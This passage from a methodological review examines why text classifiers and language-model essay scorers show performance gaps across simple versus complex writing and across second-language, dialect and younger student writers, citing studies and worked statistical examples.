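The 2022 study compared its detectors' AUCs across groups of students rather than kinds of writing. The gaps between boys and girls ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. Among the four shared behaviours, numerical representation had the largest gap, with an AUC of 0.93 for girls and 0.82 for boys. Under the same assumptions as before, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about 0.00 to 0.22, so it is about as uncertain as the largest gaps for complexity.

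Researchers have described gaps of this size differently. *Detecting SMART Model Cognitive Operations in Mathematical Problem-Solving Process*, an earlier conference version of the study by Zhang, Andres and colleagues, called the gender differences small, and the journal version called them "small to moderate". In 2025, Zhang counted a gap of 0.110 for the same behaviour as noticeable.

The researchers directly compared three racial and ethnic groups (African American, Hispanic and white students), and the gaps for the four shared behaviours were all between 0.08 and 0.10. But these groups had only 6, 18 and 8 students. The lowest AUC in the study was 0.46, for outcome orientation among students of two or more races. It comes from 12 records, perhaps three of them negative, by five students, and its interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.86. The researchers suggested that the small sample might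 explain the result.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the detectors were relatively robust to bias, partly because no group consistently had the best or the worst results. That is reassuring if a school combines all the detectors into one judgement, but less so if each detector triggers its own hint. A boy whose numerical reasoning goes unrecognised is not helped by a better detector of outcome orientation. Combining results would also obscure the effect of syntactic complexity, because the gaps for contextual representation and data transformation run in opposite directions and would nearly cancel out in an average.

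The two studies cannot show whether complexity and demographic differences are connected, because neither reports how complex each group's writing was. The closest evidence is about length. In 2022, girls wrote longer plans than boys, and African American students tended to write longer responses than Hispanic or white students, though with a lot of variation.

### What Zhang contributed and what a replication would need

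To Zhang's knowledge, no earlier study had tested whether detectors of this kind work equally well on simple and complex language. Zhang measured three kinds of complexity separately, kept each student's records in a single fold, and reported all 24 AUCs. Readers needed the unremarkable ones to correct for the number of comparisons and to notice that the detectors score lower on the halves of the data than on the whole.

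Zhang presented the study at the American Educational Research Association's annual meeting in Denver in April 2025 and planned to repeat the analysis on datasets with a wider range of complexity. No replication seems to have been published since. In *Large Language Models Generalize SRL Prediction to New Languages*, Borchers, Zhang and colleagues studied a related question using transcripts of students thinking aloud. They found that detectors of self-regulated learning carried over to new languages within a subject area but not to a different subject area. The detectors that Zhang and colleagues built for pairs of students in 2026 extend the approach to conversations but do not repeat the complexity test.

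A replication could use the same design with more students. If positive rates were similar to those in the CueThink records, it would need about 600 records, each from a different student, to detect a difference between AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75 with 80% power. Correcting for 12 comparisons would raise that to about 1,070.

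## Why a gap appears and whether the classifier is at fault

A developer who has ruled out chance and found a lower AUC on complex writing may conclude that the classifier handles complex language badly. That conclusion depends on three further premises:

1. The two groups of texts do not differ in anything else that affects the AUC, such as length or topic.
2. The labels are equally accurate in both groups.
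3. Both groups contain equally good evidence of the property, so a better classifier could do equally well on both.

In student writing, there are reasons to doubt all three.

### Differences other than complexity

Groups with different positive rates often also contain different kinds of positives, which can cause an AUC gap even though the difference in rates alone cannot. Suppose a classifier detects plans in student writing. However complex the sentences are, it ranks a text with an explicit plan above a text with no plan 95% of the time, and a text that only hints at a plan above one with no plan 65% of the time. If half the plans in the simple group are explicit, the AUC there is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. If four fifths of the plans in the complex group are explicit, the AUC there is 0.89. The gap is 0.09, although the classifier detects each kind of plan equally well in both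 groups.

The mix of cases matters in medicine too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that found 98% of all hip fractures on X-rays but only 90% of the subtle ones, so it would find a smaller share of fractures at a hospital where more of them are subtle.

Length can have a similar effect, since a longer answer gives a student more chances to show the property. It can also have the opposite effect, because some language models process only the beginning of a long text. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) studied 20,759 essays by American students using an embedding model that ignores everything after the first 512 tokens. The essays averaged 413 words, so the model probably missed the endings of many of the longer ones. A detector using the same embeddings could miss a plan in the last paragraph, and the developer might wrongly attribute the error to long sentences.

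The question that students answer can affect both their syntax and how easy the property is to recognise. Zhang's 182 records cover 24 mathematics problems. If the problems that produced simple sentences also produced unmistakable equations, differences between the problems, rather than syntax, could explain the gap for data transformation. A developer can check this by counting only pairs of texts that answer the same question. Zhang's data would leave few such pairs because they average fewer than eight records per problem.

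### Errors in the labels

Long or tangled sentences may be harder for people to label, and wrong labels lower the measured AUC even when the classifier is right. Suppose that a share $a$ of the texts labelled positive are really negative, a share $b$ of those labelled negative are really positive, and the mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's scores. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

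If the true AUC is 0.85 in both groups, and 10% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative labels are wrong in the complex group only, the measured AUC for that group is 0.78. The classifier would appear to do worse on complex writing, but labelling errors would cause the entire 0.07 gap.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that only 60% of the X-rays showing degenerative joint disease had the correct label, "abnormal". The model's AUC for that disease was 0.76, compared with 0.91 for abnormal X-rays in general. The disease is also hard to see, so bad labels may explain only part of the lower AUC.

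Labelling mistakes can also hide a gap. If the labellers and the classifier both treat "because" as a sign of reasoning, they make the same mistakes, and the measured AUC is too high. Agreement figures for the whole dataset, such as the kappas for Zhang's detectors, don't show whether labellers agreed less on complex texts. To find out, two people can independently label a sample from each group.

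### Scarce training texts and complexity as evidence

A classifier may do badly on complex writing because its training data contained little of it. This is a fault in the classifier, but the developer can often fix it by collecting more complex texts. To test this explanation, the developer can retrain the classifier with increasing numbers of complex texts and see whether the AUC on complex test texts rises. Scarcity in the detectors' own training data is an unlikely explanation for Zhang's gaps, because median splits put about half the records in each group, so cross-validation would normally have given each network plenty of both. Scarcity could still affect the embedding model, whose training data may have included little mathematical writing by twelve-year-olds.

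Sometimes a text's complexity is itself evidence of the property the classifier is meant to detect. If equations tend to come with simple syntax, as Zhang suggests, then a detector of data transformation that gives higher scores to simple syntax is using a real clue. When the texts are split into halves by syntax, that clue is less useful within each half, so the detector can do worse in both halves than overall without mishandling either kind of language.

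Whether a classifier should use such a clue depends on what the classifier is meant to measure. Complex sentences are relevant to a test of writing skill but irrelevant to a test of teamwork. The equation is part of what a data transformation detector should find, but the short sentences around it are not.

### The best possible classifier

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, showed that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose data differ. By the best possible model they mean one whose score for a text, $R$, is the true probability that a text like it has the property:

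$$R = P(Y = 1 \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the text and $Y$ is the label. Such a model has unlimited data and no flaws, but it still cannot resolve a text that is truly ambiguous. Suppose two classes write three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Chance of being positive | Share in class 1 | Share in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly has a plan | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 20% | 80% |
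| Clearly lacks a plan | 10% | 40% | 10% |

In each class, half the answers are positive. The best possible model has an AUC of 0.88 in class 1 and 0.64 in class 2, and training could not close that gap without information that the answers don't contain.

Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several ways groups can differ. The groups here are first-language and second-language writers. In covariate shift and outcome shift, the text determines the label, as when people label answers by reading them. In label shift and presentation shift, the property being classified exists first and shapes the text, as when an interview has established which students hold a misconception.

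| Case | What differs between the groups | Example | What accounts for unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The texts, but not how texts relate to labels | Second-language writers give more ambiguous answers, and labellers treat identical answers identically | Differences in the texts |
| Outcome shift | The label that a given text receives | A more lenient teacher labels the second-language writers' answers | Neither the texts nor the labels alone |
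| Label shift | The positive rate | The misconception is more common among second-language writers, but those who have it describe it in the same way as others | Differences in the positive rate |
| Presentation shift | How people with the same label write | The misconception is equally common, but second-language writers describe it differently | Neither the texts nor the labels alone |

The last column applies to a model whose only input is the text. Even the best possible model is not guaranteed to perform equally well on both groups in any of the four cases. Label shift changes only the proportion of positives, so it can change accuracy but not the AUC.

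### Weighted evaluation

To find out whether a particular difference accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the test set so that it resembles one group in that respect. Suppose a detector is right more often on long texts than on short ones, and complex texts tend to be long:

| | Long texts | Short texts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple group | 20 texts, 90% correct | 80 texts, 70% correct | 74% |
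| Complex group | 80 texts, 90% correct | 20 texts, 70% correct | 86% |

The developer controls for length as follows:

1. Estimate the probability that a text of a given length belongs to the complex group. Here it is 0.8 for long texts and 0.2 for short ones.
2. Give every text in the whole test set that probability as its weight.
3. Calculate the weighted accuracy, which is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.
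4. Subtract this from the complex group's own accuracy, also 86%. The difference is 0, so length accounts for the gap.

For an AUC, each pair of texts counts in proportion to the product of their weights. Pfohl and colleagues use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The same method can be used to find a weakness that the raw figures don't show. If the detector were ten points less accurate on complex texts of either length, the complex group's accuracy would be 76%, slightly better than the simple group's 74%. But it would be 3.2 points below the weighted accuracy of 79.2%. That difference is much smaller than ten points because the reweighted test set still includes the complex texts. Reweighting only the simple group to match the complex group's lengths would give the full ten points, but each of the 20 long simple texts would then count four times as much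 as it normally does, and a few unusual ones could distort the result. Pfohl and colleagues prefer to reweight the whole test set because this avoids such extreme weights.

Testing whether the difference is 0 amounts to a conditional independence test, which checks whether scores and labels are unrelated to group membership among texts with the same value of the controlled feature. If the developer controls for the score, the test compares calibration by checking whether texts with the same score are equally likely to be positive in both groups. If the developer controls for the entire text and the model has no other input, the test checks whether identical texts are equally likely to be positive in both groups.

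Controlling for the entire text is useless when the groups are levels of complexity. The text determines which group it belongs to, so every weight is 1 or 0 and the reweighted test set is the group itself. The difference is therefore 0 however bad the classifier is. A developer comparing simple and complex texts has to control for something narrower, such as length, question or topic. Controlling for the entire text is easier when the groups are groups of writers, because people from different groups can write similar texts.

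Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data, using 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. The results generally agreed with it. They also used Californian census data to predict income and enrolment in public health insurance. Differences in age, education and other recorded features accounted for more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups in the income predictions than in the insurance predictions. They did not test text classifiers.

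The method requires the developer to choose what to control for, which takes some knowledge of what causes what. It also requires a test set that represents the students who will use the classifier. If second-language writers without a plan often abandon the task and the dataset contains only finished work, the data will overstate how often second-language writers plan. Most importantly, the method cannot distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by a badly trained model. If a poor detector fails on all short texts, length will account for its gap, even though a better detector might not fail on those texts.

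### Worse service for some students

A student whose misconception goes unnoticed is harmed just as much when the best possible classifier would also have missed it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that fairness depends on what happens when people use a model, and that even an accurate model can make disparities worse.

The cause still matters because it determines what would help. If the answers are ambiguous, retraining won't make them clearer, and lowering the classifier's performance on the other group would help nobody. But such a gap is unavoidable only given those texts. A school can ask a follow-up question, let students answer aloud or have a teacher read the uncertain cases. If the classifier is reacting to wording that doesn't matter, the developer should fix the classifier.

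### Changing the wording and nothing else

Controlled rewriting tests the effect of wording more directly. The developer simplifies or elaborates a text while keeping its meaning, has people confirm that the label still applies, and compares the classifier's scores for the two versions. Both versions have the same author, topic and true label, so none of these can explain a change in score.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how misleading it can be to compare different texts. They measured the effect of length on a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive, which should hardly respond to length. The more they skewed their selection so that long reviews were more often positive, the larger the effect of length appeared when they compared average scores. When they instead had a language model lengthen or shorten the reviews and compared versions of the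 same review, the effect was close to zero.

More data would not solve the problem with simple comparisons. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, proved this for panels of language models that mark answers. In their simplified case, the scores depend on an answer's quality and on a surface feature such as length. Swapping the roles of quality and the surface feature leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited scores cannot reveal which one the models agree about. Comparing an answer with its rewrite can reveal this, because subtracting one version's score from the other's cancels out quality. A developer with reliable labels is in a better position, but labels cannot separate complexity from other features that vary with it.

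Testing with altered texts comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for language models in a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the label, such as replacing one neutral word with another, and count how often the prediction changes. Its directional tests make a change with a known effect, such as adding an insult to a complaint, and check that the score does not move the wrong way. Neither kind needs labelled texts. Replacing neutral words changed 9% to 16% of predictions by commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

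In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for rewriting texts with 189 grammatical features found across 50 dialects of English, such as "he speak" for "he speaks". Leading models did significantly worse on the rewritten texts in tasks such as question answering, and training on rewritten texts reduced the drop in performance.

Ziems and colleagues also had 72 native speakers check the results. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were more than 95% accurate. But a text may need many changes, and the errors accumulate. If eight changes are each right 95% of the time, all eight are right in only about 66% of texts. Only 83% of the altered questions in Chicano English and 66% of those in Indian English were entirely acceptable. *EnDive* (2025) replaced the rules with a language model, GPT-4o, which translated texts into five dialects after seeing three examples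 of each.

### Reading the result of a rewriting test

Suppose the AUC is 0.85 on simple texts and 0.75 on complex ones. The developer rewrites every simple text in elaborate language and every complex text in simple language. If simplifying the complex texts raises their AUC to 0.85 and elaborating the simple texts lowers theirs to 0.75, the wording is responsible for the gap. If both AUCs stay about the same, the gap comes from something else about the texts, such as a larger share of borderline cases among the complex ones. A result in between suggests that both contribute.

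The developer should measure how elaboration changes the scores of positives and negatives separately. Elaboration may lower all scores equally, which comparing AUCs would not reveal, or it may mainly lower the positives' scores, which reduces the AUC. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) measures score changes separately for supported and refuted claims in models that judge whether evidence supports a claim.

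Comparing versions of the same texts also needs less data. In the earlier example with 91 different texts in each group, the gap of 0.10 had a standard error of 0.075. If the developer instead had two versions of the same 91 texts, and the two AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.035 and the same gap would be clearly significant.

### Two experiments with language models

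Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that marks students' short answers about situations such as a conflict in a group project. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so writing quality is construct-irrelevant. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite 545 answers at several reading levels, measured by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and marked them again on the same scale from 1 to 5. The results included:

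| Average reading grade | Average words | Average score | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| 4.7 | 47 | 3.00 | −0.09 |
| 7.6 | 48 | 3.10 | −0.01 |
| 10.5 (original answers) | 54 | 3.11 | |
| 13.2 | 49 | 3.22 | +0.10 |

In one case, a rewrite lowered an answer's reading level from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5 and the score stayed at 4.6. Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, conclude that sentence structure and vocabulary have little effect on the system's scores. The effects are small, but nearly all go in the same direction, and the simplest versions score 0.33 points lower than the most complex ones. The simpler wording may have lowered the scores, or the rewrites may have lost content, since the simplest versions are 22% shorter than the originals. Walsh and Ivan do not report having people check whether the rewrites kept the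 meaning. They report average scores rather than AUCs, so the experiment does not show whether the system ranks simple answers less accurately.

Kunievsky and Pertusi used rewriting to explain why students from poorer families scored an average of 0.67 points lower on their essays than richer students, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each essay at six levels of style and trained models on the human marks to score the new versions. More polished versions scored higher, but the gap hardly changed at any level. They attributed 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how essays from the two groups were marked.

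This calculation assumes that rewriting leaves the content unchanged and raises or lowers both groups' scores equally. The researchers tested the second assumption by comparing the effect of moving from one level to another in each group, and the effects were nearly equal. The split is still uncertain, because content and style are closely connected. Measures of style could also explain about 98% of the variation in marks that the embeddings could explain. When GPT-4o rewrote the essays without a target level, the share attributed to style fell to 18.5%. Style also seemed to matter more for some tasks, accounting for 45% of the gap on a question about distance learning.

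### When rewriting goes wrong

A rewrite can change what the student said. Answers A and B in the section on measuring complexity describe the same solution, so a detector of solution steps should treat them alike. But answer A gives a reason for subtracting five ("because it was added on"), while answer B only mentions "the added five", so a detector of causal explanations might be right to label them differently.

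A language model may not catch such changes. Kunievsky and Pertusi had GPT-4o compare its own rewrites with the originals, and it rejected between 0.2% and 4% of them at each level. In their printed example, the most polished version mentions a "structured opportunity" for summer learning, an idea that is not in the student's paragraph. A safer check is to have people label the new versions without seeing the original or its label. The developer should drop pairs whose labels differ and report how many were dropped. If simplification often changes the label, complexity is probably part of the evidence for the property, and rewriting cannot separate the two.

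Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to alter only whether a film review started with a vowel, but it also corrected typos. One review's score from a model that rates text quality rose from −7.6 to −5.6, apparently because of the corrections. To solve this, they rewrite the text twice, the second time to reverse the requested change, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites of that review had corrected spelling and scored −5.6.

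Rewriting twice works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for complexity. Simplifying a text tends to remove details, and elaborating the simplified version cannot recover them. Researchers still need to compare the word counts of the two rewrites and have people check both.

Even a faithful rewrite may sound machine-made, and the classifier may react to that quality. In Kunievsky and Pertusi's study, rewriting with no target level raised the predicted scores about as much as rewriting to the fourth of the six levels. A developer can measure this effect by adding a third version that paraphrases the text at its original complexity. If the paraphrase changes the score as much as the simplification does, simplicity is not the cause.

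Text from a classifier's own underlying model might also be unusually easy for it to process. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which tests whether models can identify an author's native language after rewriting, avoids this problem by never having a model classify abstracts it rewrote. Walsh and Ivan's scoring system used models from the same GPT-5 family as the rewriter, so their result would be stronger if it also held with another company's model.

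### Checks for each explanation

| Explanation for the gap | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Different positive rates | Compare the positives' scores between groups, then the negatives' | Both match, and only measures such as accuracy differ |
| More borderline cases in one group | Have people rate how clearly each text shows or lacks the property, then compare groups among equally clear texts | The gap shrinks |
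| Text length | Reweight by word count, and check whether the model cuts off long texts | The gap shrinks, or the errors are mostly in texts that the model cut off |
| Topic or task | Count only pairs that answer the same question | The gap shrinks |
| Noisier labels | Have two people relabel a sample from each group, and recalculate the AUCs with the corrected labels | Agreement is lower in one group, and the gap shrinks after correction |
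| Too few such texts in training | Add more of them and retrain | The AUC rises in that group |
| Complexity is evidence of the property | Have people label rewritten texts without seeing the originals | Changing the complexity often changes the label |
| The texts are ambiguous | Give the texts alone to experts and to several other classifiers, and compare their answers with labels based on fuller information | They all do worse on the same group |
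| The classifier reacts to wording | Compare simple, elaborate and paraphrased versions of the same texts | The AUC changes with complexity but not with paraphrasing |

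## What the gaps mean for learners who write differently

When a classifier does worse on simple or complex writing, it makes more errors on some students' work than on others'. Teachers worry most about younger students, second-language writers, dialect speakers and students with dyslexia. Not all of these students write simple texts, though, and many other students do.

### Who writes simple texts

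Age strongly affects sentence structure. In 1965, Kellogg Hunt found that American schoolchildren averaged 8.6 words per T-unit in grade 4, 11.5 in grade 8 and 14.4 in grade 12. If a test set mixed these grades, most of the fourth-graders' writing would fall in the simple half. Students in one class are nearly the same age, so other differences matter more.

Whether second-language writers fall into the "simple writing" group depends on the measure. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Classifiers of Educational Forum Posts* (Sha, Rakovic and colleagues, 2021) reports word counts for about 3,700 forum posts by students at Monash University in Australia. Posts by native English speakers averaged 146 words, 79 of them different, and posts by second-language speakers averaged 121 words, 68 of them different. The second-language writers look simpler by length, but the type-token ratio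 calculated from these averages is 0.54 for native speakers and 0.56 for second-language speakers, and the Maas index is about 0.025 for both. Splitting the posts at the median of either vocabulary measure would therefore hardly separate the two groups.

A writer's first language is also a weaker guide to their individual writing than it might seem. In the TOEFL essays that Gayed studied, human raters placed 27% of the Arabic speakers' essays in the low band and 18% in the high band. For Hindi speakers, the figures were 3% and 58%. A single category for "second-language writers" would combine these groups and hide the difference between them, though the bands measure quality rather than complexity.

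Dialect may not change complexity. "He speak" has as many words and clauses as "he speaks", and a dialect speaker can write sentences of any length and depth. Dyslexia can raise or lower measured complexity. A student may avoid words that are hard to spell, which makes the vocabulary simpler, but misspellings count as rare words and as additional distinct words.

Writing tools can also move students between the "simple" and "complex" halves. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines compositions by 90 secondary-school students in Hong Kong who wrote in English with help from language models. The first 44 students used models from before ChatGPT, and the other 46 could use newer ones. The newer models raised the marks and lexical diversity of weaker writers, which could mask their ability. The first 44 students wrote stories and the others wrote feature articles,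 so the task may explain part of the difference. But a student who struggles with English can now hand in a text that a program places in the "complex" half, and a complexity test on older essays may no longer describe that student's work.

### Why one test cannot replace the other

Because the overlap is only partial, a large gap between groups of students can almost disappear when a developer divides their texts by complexity. Suppose half the students in a test set write in a second language and their texts are on average half a standard deviation simpler than the others'. About 60% of their texts then fall in the simple half, along with 40% of the native speakers' texts. Suppose also that a detector correctly classifies 70% of the second-language writers' texts and 85% of the native speakers', whatever their complexity:

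| | Second-language share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple half | 60% | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 85% = 76% |
| Complex half | 40% | 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 85% = 79% |

A 15-point gap between the two groups of students shrinks to 3 points when the texts are grouped by complexity instead. A developer would need about 240 texts to detect the 15-point gap with 80% power, and about 6,000 to detect the 3-point gap. Likewise, if the detector's accuracy depended only on complexity, a 15-point gap between simple and complex texts would appear as a 3-point gap between the two groups of students.

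Results for five older language models illustrate the problem. Dubreuil and colleagues had the models judge whether online posts supported or opposed a politician or policy. They divided some datasets by Flesch reading ease and another by whether a program classified the tweet as African American or Standard American English. For each group, they compared the share of posts the model recognised as supporting (or opposing) the target with the share it recognised in other groups. The average sizes of these differences were:

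| Model | By complexity | By dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Flan | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Llama 3 was the most even of the five models on complexity, but not on dialect. Falcon was by far the least even on complexity, yet had the second-smallest differences on dialect. The two columns are based on different posts because the datasets used for complexity contained too few tweets in African American English. Chance also inflates both columns, since the researchers averaged absolute differences. In one of the largest differences, Mistral was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in easy-to-read posts, though that figure is probably based on only about 20 posts.

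A demographic gap can affect even a group that writes well. The Hechinger Report described a test by ETS in which GPT-4o marked 13,000 essays and penalised Asian Americans, who were on average the strongest writers in the set. The model gave only three essays the top mark of 6, while human raters gave it to 732. The shortage of top marks may therefore have lowered Asian American students' scores more than others'. A developer checking only for poor performance on simple writing would have missed this gap.

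Testing each kind of group separately can still miss a problem where they overlap, for example among second-language writers of complex texts. Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues, in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a measure for such combinations, the residual fairness gap:

$$\text{RFG}_{ab} = M_{ab} - \frac{M_a + M_b}{2}$$

Here $M$ is any measure of performance, $a$ and $b$ are two groups, and $ab$ is their overlap. Suppose a detector's accuracy is 0.80 on complex texts and 0.70 on texts by second-language writers, which average to 0.75. If its accuracy on complex texts by second-language writers is 0.60, the gap is −0.15. Deho and colleagues applied the measure to models that predicted test anxiety from questionnaires. The models did better than the average for non-white migrants, and results for white women were mixed. The test set contained only about 21 migrants, so the results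 are better evidence that combined groups need their own test than that these particular groups differ.

### Physics explanations in weak language

The most direct evidence on weak writing comes from *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026), which measured the quality of students' language instead of their background. The study used 116 explanations, averaging 35 words, by ninth-graders at four schools in Hamburg. The students had to explain why one astronaut cannot hear another shouting in space but can hear him faintly when their helmets touch.

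A physics education expert gave each explanation two scores. The first, from 0 to 2, was for conceptual understanding. A full explanation had to say that sound cannot travel through empty space and that it can travel through the touching helmets. The second, from 0 to 4, was for vocabulary, sentence structure and cohesion, which together made up linguistic quality. Spelling and punctuation did not count. A second expert rated about a third of the texts and agreed closely with the first on both scores (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.91).

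The researchers then used eleven methods to score the understanding shown in the explanations. Nine methods combined one of three embedding models with one of three small classifiers, trained by cross-validation. The other two were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which received the scoring rules and an instruction to ignore linguistic quality. The machine scores agreed with the expert's on 67% to 78% of the explanations.

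Among explanations with the same expert score for understanding, all eleven methods were more likely to underestimate those with weaker language. Comparing explanations with different scores would have obscured this pattern, because weakly worded explanations tended to have low scores and a method cannot underestimate a score of 0. Each one-point drop in linguistic quality multiplied the odds of underestimation by between 1.3 and 3.9. If a method underestimated 10 explanations for every 90 it scored correctly, it would underestimate 13 to 39 for every 90 among explanations one point weaker in language. By contrast, only two of the methods were significantly more likely to overestimate well-written explanations.

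The result is less certain than "all eleven" suggests. It was statistically significant for only five methods, and all eleven scored the same 116 texts, so a few unusual explanations could have pushed every result in the same direction. Each of the nine trained methods underestimated only 7 to 17 explanations. Errors by the expert could also explain a small part of the pattern, as with the human ratings of the TOEFL essays. Linguistic quality and understanding correlated at 0.50, so the expert's high scores for weakly worded explanations were somewhat more likely to be too high.

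That correlation could also explain the trained methods' errors. When better language usually accompanies better physics, a classifier can improve its average accuracy by treating language as evidence of understanding. It will then misjudge students whose language doesn't match their understanding, such as a recent immigrant who knows physics well but is still learning the language. Feser and Tschisgale suggest that imprecise wording also makes the evidence of understanding harder to find, which could explain errors by every method.

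### First language and TOEFL scores

Gayed's study of first-language bias tested Gemma 3, a model whose weights anyone can download, after training it further on 480 marked essays. None of the eight essay questions in the test appeared in that training. Overall, the model's performance looked even. It chose the same band as the human raters for between 76% and 80% of the essays from each of the 11 language groups. Separating the bands gave a different picture:

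| Essays placed in the correct band | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Low band | 20% (of 15 essays) | 64% |
| Medium band | 64% | 92% |
| High band | 86% | 52% |
| All essays | 77% | 79% |

The model gave German speakers higher scores than other writers in the same band, and Japanese speakers lower ones. It therefore moved nearly half of the Japanese speakers' best essays down a band, but only one in seven of the German speakers'. It also moved most of the German speakers' few weak essays up. The 11 languages ranked in almost the same order in every band, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

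The number of training essays by speakers of each language does not explain the pattern either. The training set had 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers slightly high. In an earlier study, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) found that a version of GPT-3.5 also scored German speakers higher than human raters did, by 0.29 standard deviations. Gayed notes that exact human scores or a second human rating could show whether the essays within a band differ in quality, but the public dataset has only the bands.

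### Why the results conflict

Not every study finds a disadvantage for second-language writers. *Is GPT-4 fair?* (Rodrigues, Xavier and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's marks on short answers with human marks and found that GPT-4 was more lenient but kept consistent standards across subjects and groups of people. According to Feser and Tschisgale, its accuracy did not differ between native and non-native speakers.

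The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of groups. A program's scores can depend on linguistic quality and still differ little by first language, because many non-native speakers write well. Suppose that non-native speakers average half a point lower on the physics study's linguistic scale, and that each point lower doubles the odds of underestimation. If the program underestimates 10% of native speakers' answers, it would underestimate about 14% of non-native speakers'. A study would need about 1,300 answers per group to detect that difference reliably.

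The kind of language problem also matters. Feser and Tschisgale cite several studies in which spelling mistakes and minor grammatical errors had little systematic effect on machine scores for content, and their own linguistic scale excluded spelling. A program could easily recognise "vibrashun" but miss the idea in "the helmet does it to the other one". A developer who tests a detector only by adding spelling mistakes may therefore conclude too much from a good result.

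In essay scoring, the model may give language more weight than people do. Feser and Tschisgale attribute this conclusion to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Blackbox of LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*. A 2026 conference paper, *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, describes the same tendency in 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The language model Qwen and the human raters gave similar overall scores, but Qwen put more weight on grammar, vocabulary and complex syntax, especially in high-scoring essays. The human raters tolerated small errors and paid more attention to content. They also considered visual presentation, which is not much better than syntax as a measure of English. Agreement with human raters is a poor test of fairness when the raters have irrelevant preferences of their own.

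### Classifiers that look for AI-written text

The best-known case of harm to second-language writers involves programs that flag text as AI-written. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of these programs on 91 TOEFL essays and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, all written by people. On average, the programs flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays but only about 5% of the American ones. Many such programs relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and treated low scores as a sign of AI writing. Second-language writers often use common words in predictable combinations, which lowers their scores.

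The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the essays. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the share flagged fell from 61% to about 12%, even though the essays now contained AI-written text. This is strong evidence that the programs were reacting to simple wording. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from about 5% to 57%. This result is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays and flagging them was not entirely wrong.

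Later results are more mixed. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, built their own classifiers for essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. But the Desklib classifier that Basu and colleagues tested in 2025 had a lower true positive rate for English learners than for other students.

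The GRE researchers had an easier task than Liang and colleagues because they knew the kind of essay in advance and had a large sample of real essays for training. They also combined perplexity with other linguistic features. Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose programs on a small set of essays that their developers may never have considered. The 2023 figure of 61% is therefore no guide to current programs, but the GRE result doesn't show that a program a school buys for every kind of homework is unbiased. The school needs to know the program's false positive rate for its own second-language writers.

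### When style should count

Whether it is unfair for scores to vary with writing style depends on the construct, the quality that a test is meant to measure. Language is part of the construct in an English essay test but not in a physics test, so the same change to a text can be relevant in one subject but not the other.

Shaw (2026) built a set of 180 student responses in mathematics, programming and essay writing, adding grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to each without changing its content. Two language models then marked the responses with instructions to judge content. A lower mark after such a change would be a clear error in mathematics, but in essay writing it would be an error only because the instructions excluded style.

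A science explanation graded for clarity is harder to classify. Consider four invented answers to the astronaut question:

- **Answer 1:** "No air in space so no sound. Helmets touch, sound go through helmets."
- **Answer 2:** "Space contains no medium through which sound can propagate, but the helmets, once in contact, transmit the vibrations."
- **Answer 3:** "Acoustic transmission is impeded by the absence of gravity, whereas proximity amplifies the signal."
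- **Answer 4:** "It can't go there but when they touch it then it can because of it."

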